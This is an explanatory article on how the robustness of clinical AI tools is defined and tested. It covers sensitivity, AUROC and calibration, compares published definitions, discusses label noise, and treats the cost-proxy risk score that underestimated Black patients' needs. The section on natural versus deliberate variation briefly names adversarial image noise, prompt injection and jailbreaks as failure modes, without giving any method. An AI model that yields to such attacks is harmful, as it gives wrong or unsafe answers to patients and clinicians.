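# Robustness of AI systems: achieving intended objectives when data vary, and how this is tested in clinical settings

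## Clinical AI systems and how their accuracy is measured

Robustness is how reliably an artificial intelligence (AI) system achieves its intended objectives when its input data vary. In medicine those data include X-rays, laboratory results, doctors' notes and patients' own questions, and they differ between scanners, hospitals and years. Developers usually measure a system's accuracy on one group of patients, and clinicians then use the system on others. Hospitals need to know how well the measured accuracy carries over, because they now have many such systems to choose from. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by the end of 2025, including 331 authorized that year. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorizations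 from 2023 to 2025. Authorization permits a device to be sold, but hospitals may use some of these devices rarely or not at all.

### An image classifier, a risk score and a language model

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each category it covers. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) built an early example for chest X-rays, described in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Their system was a convolutional neural network, a program that passes an image through many layers of simple arithmetic and learns the numbers used in that arithmetic from examples. It shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and returned probabilities for pneumonia and eight other findings, such as an enlarged heart.

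The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the records company Epic Systems, calculates a risk score from hospital records to estimate which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Its second version uses age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication to give each adult in the hospital a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. Epic reported in August 2025 that organizations running 731 hospitals were using this version, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

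A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and answer questions. ChatGPT, from the company OpenAI, is the example most patients will know. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask it health-related questions. The figure was 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Users in the United States can also connect their medical records, so the input may include years of test results as well as a typed question.

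The term "foundation model" is wider and means a large model that developers train once on broad data (text, images or both) and then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind today's chatbots are foundation models, but an image classifier can be built on one too. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) included chest X-ray software built on a foundation model among the developments of one week in September.

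### Training, held-out data and the same-distribution assumption

Developers train an X-ray classifier on labeled images, in this case labeled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Zech and colleagues had more than 150,000 X-rays from three hospital systems, far too many to label by hand, so they got most of their labels from software that searched the radiologists' written reports. The numbers in the network start out random or, as in this case, are copied from a network trained on ordinary photographs. The network computes a probability of pneumonia for each X-ray in a batch. A formula called the loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the labels, and the training program changes each number in the network slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The process repeats for each batch, usually going through the whole collection several times.

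Risk scores also learn from labeled cases. The second version of the sepsis model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and each hospital system can train it on data from its own patients. The Mass General Brigham hospitals trained it on about 250,000 past patient encounters (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

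A model that does well on its training cases may have learned little of use. If it is too flexible for the amount of data, it will fit chance features of those particular patients as well as signs of disease, which statisticians call overfitting. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) explains that an overfitted model usually separates sick from healthy patients less well on new data than on its training data, and that its predicted risks are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

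Developers therefore hold back some patients' data for testing. Zech and colleagues put 70% of the patients at two of their hospital systems into a training set and 10% into a tuning set, used for choices such as when to stop training. The remaining 20% formed the test set, which was not used until training was over. They split the data by patient rather than by image. One of the two collections held 112,120 X-rays from only 30,805 people, so a random split of images would have put X-rays of the same person in both the training and test sets. *Testing Independence of Exchangeable Random Variables* (2022) gives an extreme example of this problem. If a dataset contains three copies of every item and the developer sets aside a random 10% for testing, about 99% of the test items will have a copy in the training data. A program that has only memorized its training cases will then score almost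 perfectly on the test but fail on future data.

Even a clean test set supports a conclusion about future patients only if we assume that the test patients and future patients are independent random draws from the same distribution. Here, a distribution is the pattern of frequencies among the patients a hospital receives, including the mix of ages, illnesses and machines, and the relation between what an X-ray shows and what the patient has.

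Given that, the mathematics is generous. Let m be the number of test patients. By a result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the error rate on the test set differs from the true error rate by more than ε is at most

2 · exp(−2mε²).

With 1,000 test patients, the two rates will be within 4.3 percentage points of each other in at least 95% of such draws. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) stresses that this holds for any model, training method and training set. The estimate is sound even if nobody understands how the network reaches its answers or has a theory of what pneumonia looks like.

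The bound holds only if the test cases come from the population in which the system will work, and it provides no way to check this. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), a study of photograph classifiers, adds that the model must not depend on the test set, as it would if a developer tried fifty versions and kept whichever scored best there. The study also notes that it is hard to show that two sets of data share a distribution, since researchers seldom have a precise definition of the distribution. A distribution can change over time. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook, gives the example of a program that recognizes cars. Photographs from a short period satisfy the assumption of a shared distribution, but a collection that spans decades does not, because the cars have changed. A difference between the data used to build a model and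 the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

For language models, the assumption is difficult even to state. Their training text is so large and varied that, as the same textbook notes, the line between familiar and unfamiliar tasks blurs. A developer can hold back a fifth of a hospital's patients for testing, but it is much less clear what it would mean to hold back a representative fifth of everything people might ask about their health.

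### Measuring accuracy on one example

An imaginary hospital A has a tool that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia. The hospital tests it on 1,000 held-out patients, 200 with pneumonia and 800 without.

| | Patients with pneumonia | Patients without pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool reports pneumonia | 180 (true positives) | 80 (false alarms) | 260 |
| Tool reports no pneumonia | 20 (misses) | 720 (true negatives) | 740 |
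| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, which is 180 out of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly does not flag, which is 720 out of 800, also 90%. Both are calculated from whether patients actually have the disease, which a doctor reading a new result does not yet know. The doctor needs the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, which is 180 out of 260, or 69%. Nearly a third of the tool's positive results at hospital A are false because patients without the disease outnumber those with it four to one, so a 10% error rate among them produces 80 false positives.

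Overall accuracy, the share of all 1,000 patients whom the tool classifies correctly, is also 90%. Although this is the most familiar measure, it is often the least informative, because a program that labelled every patient "no pneumonia" would be right for 800 of these patients but miss everyone who has the disease. The problem is worse with rare conditions. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, warns that a model can reach high accuracy in screening by giving everyone the majority answer.

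All of these figures depend on the decision threshold. The tool produces a probability, and the hospital sets the threshold at or above which a result counts as positive. Suppose hospital A lowers its threshold, and the tool now detects 190 of the 200 pneumonias but raises 160 false alarms. Although the network is the same, sensitivity rises to 95%, specificity falls to 80%, and the positive predictive value drops to 54%.

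The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that helps surgeons choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation by estimating the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Among 894 women, that threshold flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumors and 164 of the 460 benign ones. Clinicians from different countries named thresholds from 5% to 40%, so two hospitals could reasonably use the same model and report quite different sensitivities.

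The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure that does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Hospital A's test set contains 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. If the tool gives the pneumonia patient the higher probability in 152,000 of them, and there are no ties, its AUROC is 0.95. Random ranking would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. The AUROC cannot be calculated from the table above, because the table covers only one threshold.

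A model can have a high AUROC but a low positive predictive value. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.92. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, specificity was 96%, but only 20% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. Fewer than 2% of the encounters in the analysis were sepsis cases, so even a low false-positive rate among the rest produced more false alarms than correct alerts. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues point out that there is no AUROC above which a model becomes useful, because the measure does not reflect the consequences of false positives and false negatives.

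The AUROC also depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, not their size. If every probability from hospital A's tool were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay at 0.95, but no patient would come near any sensible threshold. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, which the AUROC does not measure. Of 100 patients to whom the tool assigns a 10% risk, about 10 should turn out to have pneumonia. Across all 1,000 patients at hospital A, the average predicted risk should be close to 20%. If it were 30%, the tool would be predicting 300 cases where there are 200.

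Poor calibration changes how many people receive treatment. The 2019 paper on calibration compares two British models of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, which other researchers had tested on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. At the customary threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011. Some scores are not meant to be probabilities. Dutta and colleagues report that a sepsis score of 60 at Mass General Brigham did not mean a 60% risk.

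These measures suit a language model only when its task has a definite answer, such as whether a patient needs urgent care. For open-ended replies, evaluators grade the text. OpenAI works with hundreds of physicians who help develop realistic scenarios and a rubric for each that describes a strong response. The rubrics cover accuracy, safety, and whether the response takes account of the patient's context and refers them to a professional when needed. Like a sensitivity figure, such a grade comes from a fixed set of test cases and may not hold for cases outside it.

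With 200 pneumonia patients in hospital A's test, the true sensitivity could plausibly lie anywhere between roughly 85% and 94%. This range accounts only for chance variation between samples from the same stream of patients. A hospital across the country may have older patients, different scanners or far fewer cases of pneumonia, and hospital A will eventually replace its own machines. It is therefore unclear whether the sensitivity of 90% and the positive predictive value of 69% would hold for patients who differ from these 1,000.

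## What it means for an AI system to be robust

An AI system is robust if it reliably achieves its intended objectives despite variations in its input data. Checking this requires specifying which objective must hold, what may vary and how widely, and how much deterioration is acceptable. Most published definitions leave out at least one of these details. For hospital A's pneumonia tool, a claim specific enough to check could be that sensitivity stays at 85% or more on each of the hospital's four X-ray machines.

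### Published definitions compared

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) is a guideline for medical AI written by a consortium of 117 experts from 50 countries. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC defined robustness in a technical report on neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2021). *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework for managing AI risks, takes the wording of its definition from a different ISO/IEC document. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers generally use the term. The European Union's AI Act requires the systems it classes as high-risk to be robust but does not define robustness, so this section uses the requirements in the European Commission's text of *Article 15* instead.

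| | What has to hold | What may vary | How much change is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working definition | The intended objectives | Input data, over a stated range | A stated tolerance |
| Lekadir and colleagues | "performance and accuracy" | "expected or unexpected variations in the input data" | Not stated |
| ISO/IEC | "level of performance" | "any circumstances" | Not stated |
| NIST | "level of performance" | "a variety of circumstances" | Not stated |
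| Xian and colleagues | "model prediction" | "distribution shifts" | Not stated |
| Article 15 | Not defined | "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment | "as resilient as possible" |

In the FUTURE-AI, ISO/IEC and NIST definitions, a robust system "maintains" its performance. This compares the system with its own earlier level, so a poor tool can meet the definition by staying equally poor. To "achieve" an objective, a tool must also be good enough in the first place. *A glossary of main terms used in the FUTURE-AI guideline* gives an even looser definition, in which a robust tool "overcomes" variations such as noise, and does not specify what must be preserved.

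No imperfect system can perform well under "any circumstances" if the phrase is read literally. Hospital A's tool missed 20 of 200 pneumonias. If a hospital received only patients like those 20, the tool's sensitivity there would be zero. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on standards for the AI Act, criticizes the ISO/IEC definition as too abstract and argues that a system may be robust in one context and not in another. NIST's "variety of circumstances" is attainable, but a system could satisfy it by performing well in just two easy circumstances.

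Unlike the other definitions, NIST's also requires a system to behave in ways that minimize potential harm to people in an unexpected setting. If someone gives the pneumonia tool an X-ray of a knee, for example, there is no level of performance to maintain, and the best response is to decline to make a prediction. Article 15 similarly allows backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, so a model that makes errors could be part of a robust system if something else catches them.

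A later ISO/IEC standard, as quoted by the software-quality website arc42, defines robustness as the "degree" to which a system can maintain its "level of functional correctness". The 2021 report uses "ability" and "level of performance" instead. The second change is mainly one of vocabulary, because functional correctness is the later standard's term for how well a system does its task. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) interprets the change from "ability" to "degree" as requiring a measurable quantity. Both the later standard and the Coalition for Health AI's *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI Implementation Guidance and Assurance for Healthcare* (2023) treat robustness as part of reliability. In these documents, reliability means performing a required function without failure for a given time under given conditions, and robustness is the part that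 concerns changing conditions.

Few definitions of robustness include both a range of input changes and a tolerance for changes in performance. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026), a study of robustness-testing software, includes both by defining robustness in terms of whether performance stays "within an acceptable tolerance under the specified input changes".

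### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

The fullest account of what a robustness claim has to contain comes from philosophy of science. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, start from everyday uses, such as calling a coffee machine robust, and point out that these leave the range of situations unspecified. Their definition has four parts. The target is what has to hold, and the modifier is what changes. The domain is the set of changes that the claim covers, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. In symbols, the target is robust if and only if

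for every m in D: d(T, T under do(M = m)) ≤ α.

Suppose hospital A tested its tool on patients X-rayed with machine 1 and now wants to know about its other three machines.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the pneumonia tool |
|---|---|---|
| T | The target in its original state | Sensitivity on machine 1, which is 90% |
| M | The modifier | The X-ray machine |
| m | One particular state of the modifier | Machine 3, for example |
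| D | The domain, the set of states that the claim covers | Machines 2 and 3 and the portable machine |
| do(M = m) | An intervention that sets the modifier to m | X-raying the patients on machine 3 instead of machine 1 |
| d | A distance between two values of the target | The difference in percentage points, ignoring its sign |
| α | The tolerance | 5 percentage points |

If sensitivity is 88% on machine 2, 86% on machine 3 and 78% on the portable machine, the distances are 2, 4 and 12 points. The tool is robust over machines 2 and 3, but not over a domain that also includes the portable machine, because the formula must hold for every m.

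The "do" comes from the mathematics of cause and effect. Hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so if the tool does badly on portable X-rays, the reason may be the machine or the patients. Setting M to "portable" means changing the machine while keeping the same selection of patients, and this avoids the common mistake of confusing the two effects. Freiesleben and Grote note that the claim can be true even if nobody carries out the intervention, as long as the target would hold if someone did. No hospital would X-ray 1,000 people four times to test software, so the evidence for such a claim is usually indirect. The modifier can also be much broader than a machine. If it is the whole stream of patients and data that the tool receives, do(M = m) means installing the tool in hospital B, where the machines, the patients and the share with pneumonia may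 all differ.

The choice of domain and tolerance depends on how the system will be used. Freiesleben and Grote would set a smaller tolerance for a clinical decision tool than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers. They suggest choosing the domain by asking which changes might occur and what worst case someone needs a guarantee for. They reject a universal domain, citing theorems that imply every model has some distribution on which its performance drops. Xian and colleagues similarly propose writing a list of the situations that matter most for each task, which they call a robustness specification.

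Under this definition, a tool is either robust or not. Robustness can also be measured by degree, as the smallest tolerance at which the tool would pass. That tolerance is 4 points for machines 2 and 3, and 12 points once the domain includes the portable machine.

The formula uses true values, which a test can only estimate. If hospital A measured sensitivity on 200 pneumonia patients with machine 1 and on 200 others with machine 2, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 6 points in either direction. A hospital that sets a tolerance of 5 points would need a much larger test to tell whether the tool meets it.

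### Stability and success

The meaning of robustness depends on the target. If the target is the system's output for a particular patient, such as a label or a risk score, robustness means that the output does not change, which is stability. If the target is a measure of the system's performance, such as sensitivity, robustness means that the system still meets its objective, which we can call success.

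*Robust Classification in ML* (2026), a paper in mathematical logic, treats robustness purely as stability. A classification is robust at a point if it holds for every input similar enough to that point, whether or not it is correct. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, has separate entries for robustness and stability. It defines stability as producing "invariant output under specified perturbations on input", and it measures success by how far performance drops.

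Many authors do not distinguish consistency from correctness when they discuss robustness. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) says a model's output should remain "stable or correct", and *AI-Enabled Digital Health Tool Implementation in Clinical Practice Settings*, a review of reviews, says a tool should perform "consistently or accurately". Xian and colleagues define robustness as consistency of prediction but list performance figures as the way to measure it.

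A failed stability check reveals an error even if nobody knows the diagnosis. Suppose someone brightens an X-ray slightly, which cannot affect whether the patient has pneumonia, and the tool's answer changes from yes to no. One of the two answers must be wrong. The ISO/IEC draft notes that tests of this kind work on data without labels. A passed check is much weaker evidence that the tool is correct, since a tool that misses the same pneumonia in both versions of the image also passes.

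A tool can also perform well on average but give unstable results for individual patients. Suppose the same 200 pneumonia patients had X-rays on two machines, and the tool missed 20 patients on each machine but missed no patient on both. Its sensitivity would be 90% on each machine, but the results for 40 patients would depend on which machine was used.

A tool that always answers "healthy" is perfectly stable, because no alteration changes its output. Its sensitivity is 0% on every machine and in every hospital, so with sensitivity as the target, it satisfies Freiesleben and Grote's formula at a tolerance of zero. They anticipate this problem and treat good performance on ordinary test data as a precondition, remarking that for a model without it "robustness is the least of its problems". But the formula does not include this precondition, so anyone who applied the formula alone would certify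 a useless tool as robust.

A robust model can perform worse than one that is not robust. For example, one model might have a sensitivity of 60% for pneumonia in each of five hospitals, while another has 95% in the hospital where its developers built it and 85% in the other four. If robustness means that sensitivity varies by no more than 5 percentage points between hospitals, only the first model is robust, but the second detects far more pneumonias in every hospital. A hospital choosing between them should not prefer the first because it is robust.

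Hospital A buys a machine that takes sharper pictures, and the tool's sensitivity rises from 90% to 97%. The 7-point distance exceeds the tolerance, so by the formula the tool is not robust to the new machine. The distance has no sign, so the formula treats gains and losses alike.

One repair is to count only drops. The ISO/IEC draft does this: a system is robust in the relevant respect if its performance drop is smaller than a threshold that the testers chose beforehand. Improvements then pass, but so do the steady 60% and the tool that always answers "healthy", because neither gets any worse. A floor deals with all of these cases. It replaces the comparison with a minimum level c that the target must reach:

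for every m in D: T under do(M = m) ≥ c.

The table applies the three rules to the four examples, with sensitivity as the target, a tolerance of 5 points and a floor of 80%.

| Sensitivity in original setting → elsewhere | Moves by at most 5 points | Drops by at most 5 points | Stays at 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "healthy": 0% → 0% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 60% → 60% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
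| 95% → 85% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 90% → 97% | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The performance floor fits the working definition best because it tests whether the system achieves its objective, regardless of how it performed in the past. A floor on sensitivity has to come with one on specificity, since a tool that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100%. For calibration, an upper limit on the size of the error is more sensible, because predicted risks can be too low or too high.

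The drop matters even if the tool stays above the 80% floor. A fall from 95% to 85% means that something in the other hospitals lowers the tool's performance, and a sixth hospital might have more of it. Buyers who see only that the tool met the floor in five hospitals would miss this warning.

Requiring an AI system's output to stay the same makes sense only for answer-preserving alterations, which are changes to an input that should leave the correct answer the same. If a patient has a clear X-ray on Monday and another X-ray on Thursday, after developing pneumonia, the output should change. Similarly, a sepsis score that stayed the same after a nurse corrected a mistyped temperature from 37°C to 40°C would probably be wrong. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* defines robustness with this restriction, covering only input variations that do not alter the underlying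 pathology.

The success reading needs no such exception, because it counts right answers whatever they are. Its own drawback is that someone has to find out the new right answer. The old diagnosis still applies to a brightened X-ray, but a doctor has to make a new diagnosis for Thursday's X-ray.

Freiesleben and Grote give an example in which stability is a defect. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image on which a model supposedly relied. Researchers found that changing the model hardly changed some of these maps, so those maps cannot explain much about any of the models.

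### One concept or several

Medical researchers use "robustness" to mean many different things. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) sorted these meanings into eight concepts. They searched three databases and other sources and included 274 papers. A paper could cover several models, kinds of data or meanings of robustness, so they counted 526 combinations of these.

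Four of the eight concern the inputs to a finished model. Input perturbations and alterations, such as blur, noise or a rotated image, were the most common, accounting for 142 of the 526 combinations (27%). The other three are missing data, adversarial attacks (in which someone alters an input on purpose to change the prediction), and external data and domain shift (for example, patients of other ages or scans made with another protocol).

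The remaining four concepts mostly concern how developers build a model. Label noise means errors in the answers the model learns from, as when developers use a record of treatment as a stand-in for a diagnosis. Imbalanced data means that one outcome is rare in the training data. It was the least common concept, with 15 combinations (3%). One study in the review, for example, predicted deaths from COVID-19 in a dataset where 11% of patients had died. Feature selection and extraction covers the choice of measurements given to the model. Model specification and learning covers the model's settings and how it is trained.

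These shares measure what researchers wrote about, not what goes wrong in hospitals. Adding noise to a public collection of X-rays is much easier than obtaining data from another hospital. The shares also depend on the search terms. Balendran and colleagues looked for "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", and they acknowledge that "stability" or "reliability" might have turned up different studies. They also left out papers that used "robust" without a clear meaning, so the term is used more vaguely in the literature as a whole than in the papers they reviewed. Their search dates from March 2023 and found almost nothing on foundation models.

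The word "robustness" has so many uses that some suspect it doesn't refer to a single concept. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) observes that different communities' understandings of robustness "overlap only a little". Freiesleben and Grote discuss a stronger view, that robustness is an umbrella term for distinct phenomena with no shared structure. A blurred image, a wrong label in the training data and an unstable explanation have little in common, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

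Freiesleben and Grote reply that the different kinds of robustness share the four-part form. For a blurred image, the target is performance and the modifier is sharpness. For label noise, the modifier is the quality of the training labels. For an unstable explanation, the target is the explanation itself. They accept that people want robustness for different purposes, and hold that this explains the variety without requiring us to give up the concept.

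The reply succeeds, but the form it relies on is so general that it fits the coffee machine too. The reply shows that people who call a model robust are making the same type of claim, and it shows what they have left out. It gives no reason to expect that a model robust in one respect will be robust in another. The evidence on deliberate attacks suggests otherwise, since Freiesleben and Grote themselves say that common defenses tend to work only against certain attacks. Both views lead to the same advice for anyone assessing a medical tool. The word "robust" on its own carries almost no information, and a result for one target and modifier should not count as evidence for another without a further argument.

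Developers have not always followed such advice. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found that about 31% had no robustness assessment. For another third, developers cited consistent performance across several datasets as evidence of robustness. Xian and colleagues consider this a convenient proxy that doesn't guarantee robustness, because the relationships between the datasets are generally unknown. In the four-part terms, these developers reported a target without knowing the modifier.

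### Accuracy, generalization, uncertainty and fairness

Accuracy is a level of performance under one set of conditions, while robustness concerns how that performance changes as conditions change. NIST notes that the two can conflict, and Freiesleben and Grote describe one source of the conflict. Some defenses against attack stop a model from using fragile patterns in the data, but those patterns may have been helping it to predict. If robustness requires performance to stay above a minimum level, it also depends on accuracy, because a system that starts below that level cannot be robust, however steady its performance is.

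Generalization is harder to tell apart from robustness, and NIST heads its definition "Robustness or generalizability". In the narrow sense, generalization means doing well on new cases from the same distribution as the training data, which is what a held-out test measures. Freiesleben and Grote consider this necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because it concerns an environment that stays the same. The wider sense also includes doing well on data from a different distribution. They still prefer the term "robustness", partly because people who use "generalization" in the wider sense seldom say which distribution they mean or how large a drop in performance they would accept. Once someone specifies both, "this tool generalizes to hospital B" and "this tool's performance is robust to the move to hospital B" mean nearly the same thing. The remaining differences are that robustness can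 also apply to targets other than performance and is explicitly about the effect of a change.

FUTURE-AI treats robustness and universality as separate principles. Robustness concerns variations in data, while universality concerns whether a system works for new patients, users and sites. In practice the two overlap. Under the guideline, developers should list differences in equipment under robustness and differences in medical equipment across settings under universality, so a new scanner falls under both.

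Uncertainty estimates weight each possible situation by how likely it is, whereas a robustness claim covers every situation in the domain equally, however rare. Suppose 2% of hospital A's pneumonia patients have their X-ray on the portable machine, where sensitivity is 78%, and the rest on machines where it is 90%. Overall sensitivity is 89.8%, so the portable machine would barely affect a forecast of the tool's performance. That forecast would be correct, but a claim that the tool is robust, with sensitivity of at least 85% on every machine, would be false. The failure of the robustness claim matters more to a patient in intensive care. Freiesleben and Grote see robustness and uncertainty as complementary. They find robustness more useful for judging a model as a whole and uncertainty more useful for a single prediction, where a doctor can give less weight to an answer that the system marks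 as doubtful.

Fairness, in the FUTURE-AI guideline, means that a tool performs the same across individuals and groups, including disadvantaged ones. This looks like robustness with the patient's group as the modifier, and Balendran and colleagues found studies that treat it that way. However, performing equally across groups is different from meeting a minimum standard in each group. If the floor is a sensitivity of 80%, a tool with 95% for men and 85% for women meets it for both but is unequal, while a tool with 60% for everyone is equal but falls below it. The "do" in the formula is also harder to interpret here, because it is much less clear what it would mean to change only a patient's sex or ethnicity than to change only the X-ray machine.

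### Natural variation and deliberate attack

Variation in data can be natural or adversarial, meaning that someone introduced it to make the system give a wrong answer. As an example of natural variation, *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* describes a model trained to detect lymphoma in dogs from cell samples at a referral center and then used in rural practices, where the disease may be more or less common and the equipment, the staff and the way samples are photographed will differ. As an example of adversarial variation, Freiesleben and Grote mention attacks on images of moles, in which noise too faint for a person to see makes a model classify the mole as malignant with high confidence.

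The difference affects what a test can establish. New equipment varies without regard to the model's weaknesses, so a good sample of realistic variations gives a fair estimate of how often the model will fail. An attacker searches the domain for a variation that makes it fail. Suppose that one in a million small alterations of an X-ray would flip the tool's answer. A test with 1,000 random alterations has about a 0.1% chance of including such a case, and in ordinary use the weakness might never matter, but an attacker who can search efficiently will still find it. Robustness to attack therefore requires the formula to hold literally "for every m", while for natural variation a tester can usually ask how many m's fail and how often they occur.

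Institutions disagree about whether robustness includes resistance to attack. Article 15 covers errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in the next, under cybersecurity. The ISO/IEC draft makes adversarial robustness one type of robustness. The FUTURE-AI consortium argued over whether to recommend systematic testing against attacks. Many of its experts considered this a matter of cybersecurity, and the final guideline grouped it with other security concerns. However, the guideline still lists adversarial attacks among the data variations that developers should consider. The working definition covers any alteration of the input, whatever the motive. It does not cover tampering with the training data or theft of patients' records, which Article 15 also counts as attacks.

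Balendran and colleagues argue that attacks are of little concern to patients and clinicians, because researchers create them and they do not occur in real clinical settings. This is plausible for an image classifier on a hospital's internal network, where an attacker would first need access to the images. It is less convincing for a chatbot that anyone can use. Xian and colleagues list prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text that a model receives) and jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards) among the ways such models fail in use. They add that natural and adversarial variation are becoming harder to tell apart, since accidentally deleting text or cropping an image can have the same effect as an attack. A chatbot receives the same input whether a patient accidentally leaves out the line about an allergy when pasting in a discharge letter or someone removes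 that line to cause harm.

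## The intended objective: correct labels, good decisions or better outcomes

Whether a system is robust depends on which objective it must keep meeting when the data vary. At hospital A, the developer of the pneumonia tool may want its answers to match the diagnoses on file, while a doctor wants to know whom to treat and a patient wants to recover. These objectives concern the label, the decision and the outcome, respectively. At a new hospital, a tool's answers can still match the diagnoses on file while doctors who follow them make worse decisions, and good decisions do not always leave patients better off.

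### Noisy labels and proxy labels

Hospital A's sensitivity of 90% means only that the tool's output matched the record for 180 of the 200 patients recorded as having pneumonia. These records serve as the labels, and some may be wrong. Balendran and colleagues describe several sources of such errors, known as label noise. When no tissue sample confirms a diagnosis, developers often rely on a consensus of experts, who may be unsure. Software that extracts labels from written reports, as in Zech and colleagues' study, also makes mistakes. A label can also be right for a whole image but wrong for part of it, such as a healthy patch of a slide that contains cancer elsewhere.

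Expert disagreement can be large. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Retina specialists settled on a reference answer for each test case. The regional retina specialists who had read the same images during screening caught only 84.8% of the cases that were vision-threatening according to the reference answers. A developer who used those readings as labels would have mislabeled about 15% of the vision-threatening cases, and a model that caught them all would have seemed to raise false alarms.

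Noise can also make a tool look less robust than it is. Suppose 10 of the 20 pneumonias that hospital A's tool "missed" were recording errors, and those patients were healthy. The true sensitivity would then be 180 out of 190, or 95%. A hospital with similar patients but more careful records would report a sensitivity 5 points higher than hospital A, even though the tool worked equally well at both.

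A proxy label records something that is easier to obtain than what the developer cares about and is used in its place. Random label errors tend to average out over many training cases, but a proxy's errors often run in one direction, so training on more data only makes the model reproduce them more closely.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-documented case of a proxy label going wrong is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Health systems in the United States use commercial risk scores to choose patients for care-management programs, which offer dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The researchers obtained one widely used score, its input data and later health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, with scores covering 2013 to 2015. The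 hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the program. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enroll them.

The score's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not race, to predict its label, which was the patient's total medical costs in the next year. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the costs and health of Black and White patients with the same score.

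| | Black patients | White patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 | 3% |
| Costs the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 | 4% |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 | 26% |

If the patient's race varies and the tolerance is 5%, the score passes when the target is costs but fails badly when the target is health. Black patients' care cost on average $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understates how ill Black patients are. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other likely barriers to care, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system.

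To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A further experiment isolated the label as the cause. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of their data. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. In the remaining third, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-condition model. The chronic-condition model was less efficient at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared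 with 16.5% under the total-cost model.

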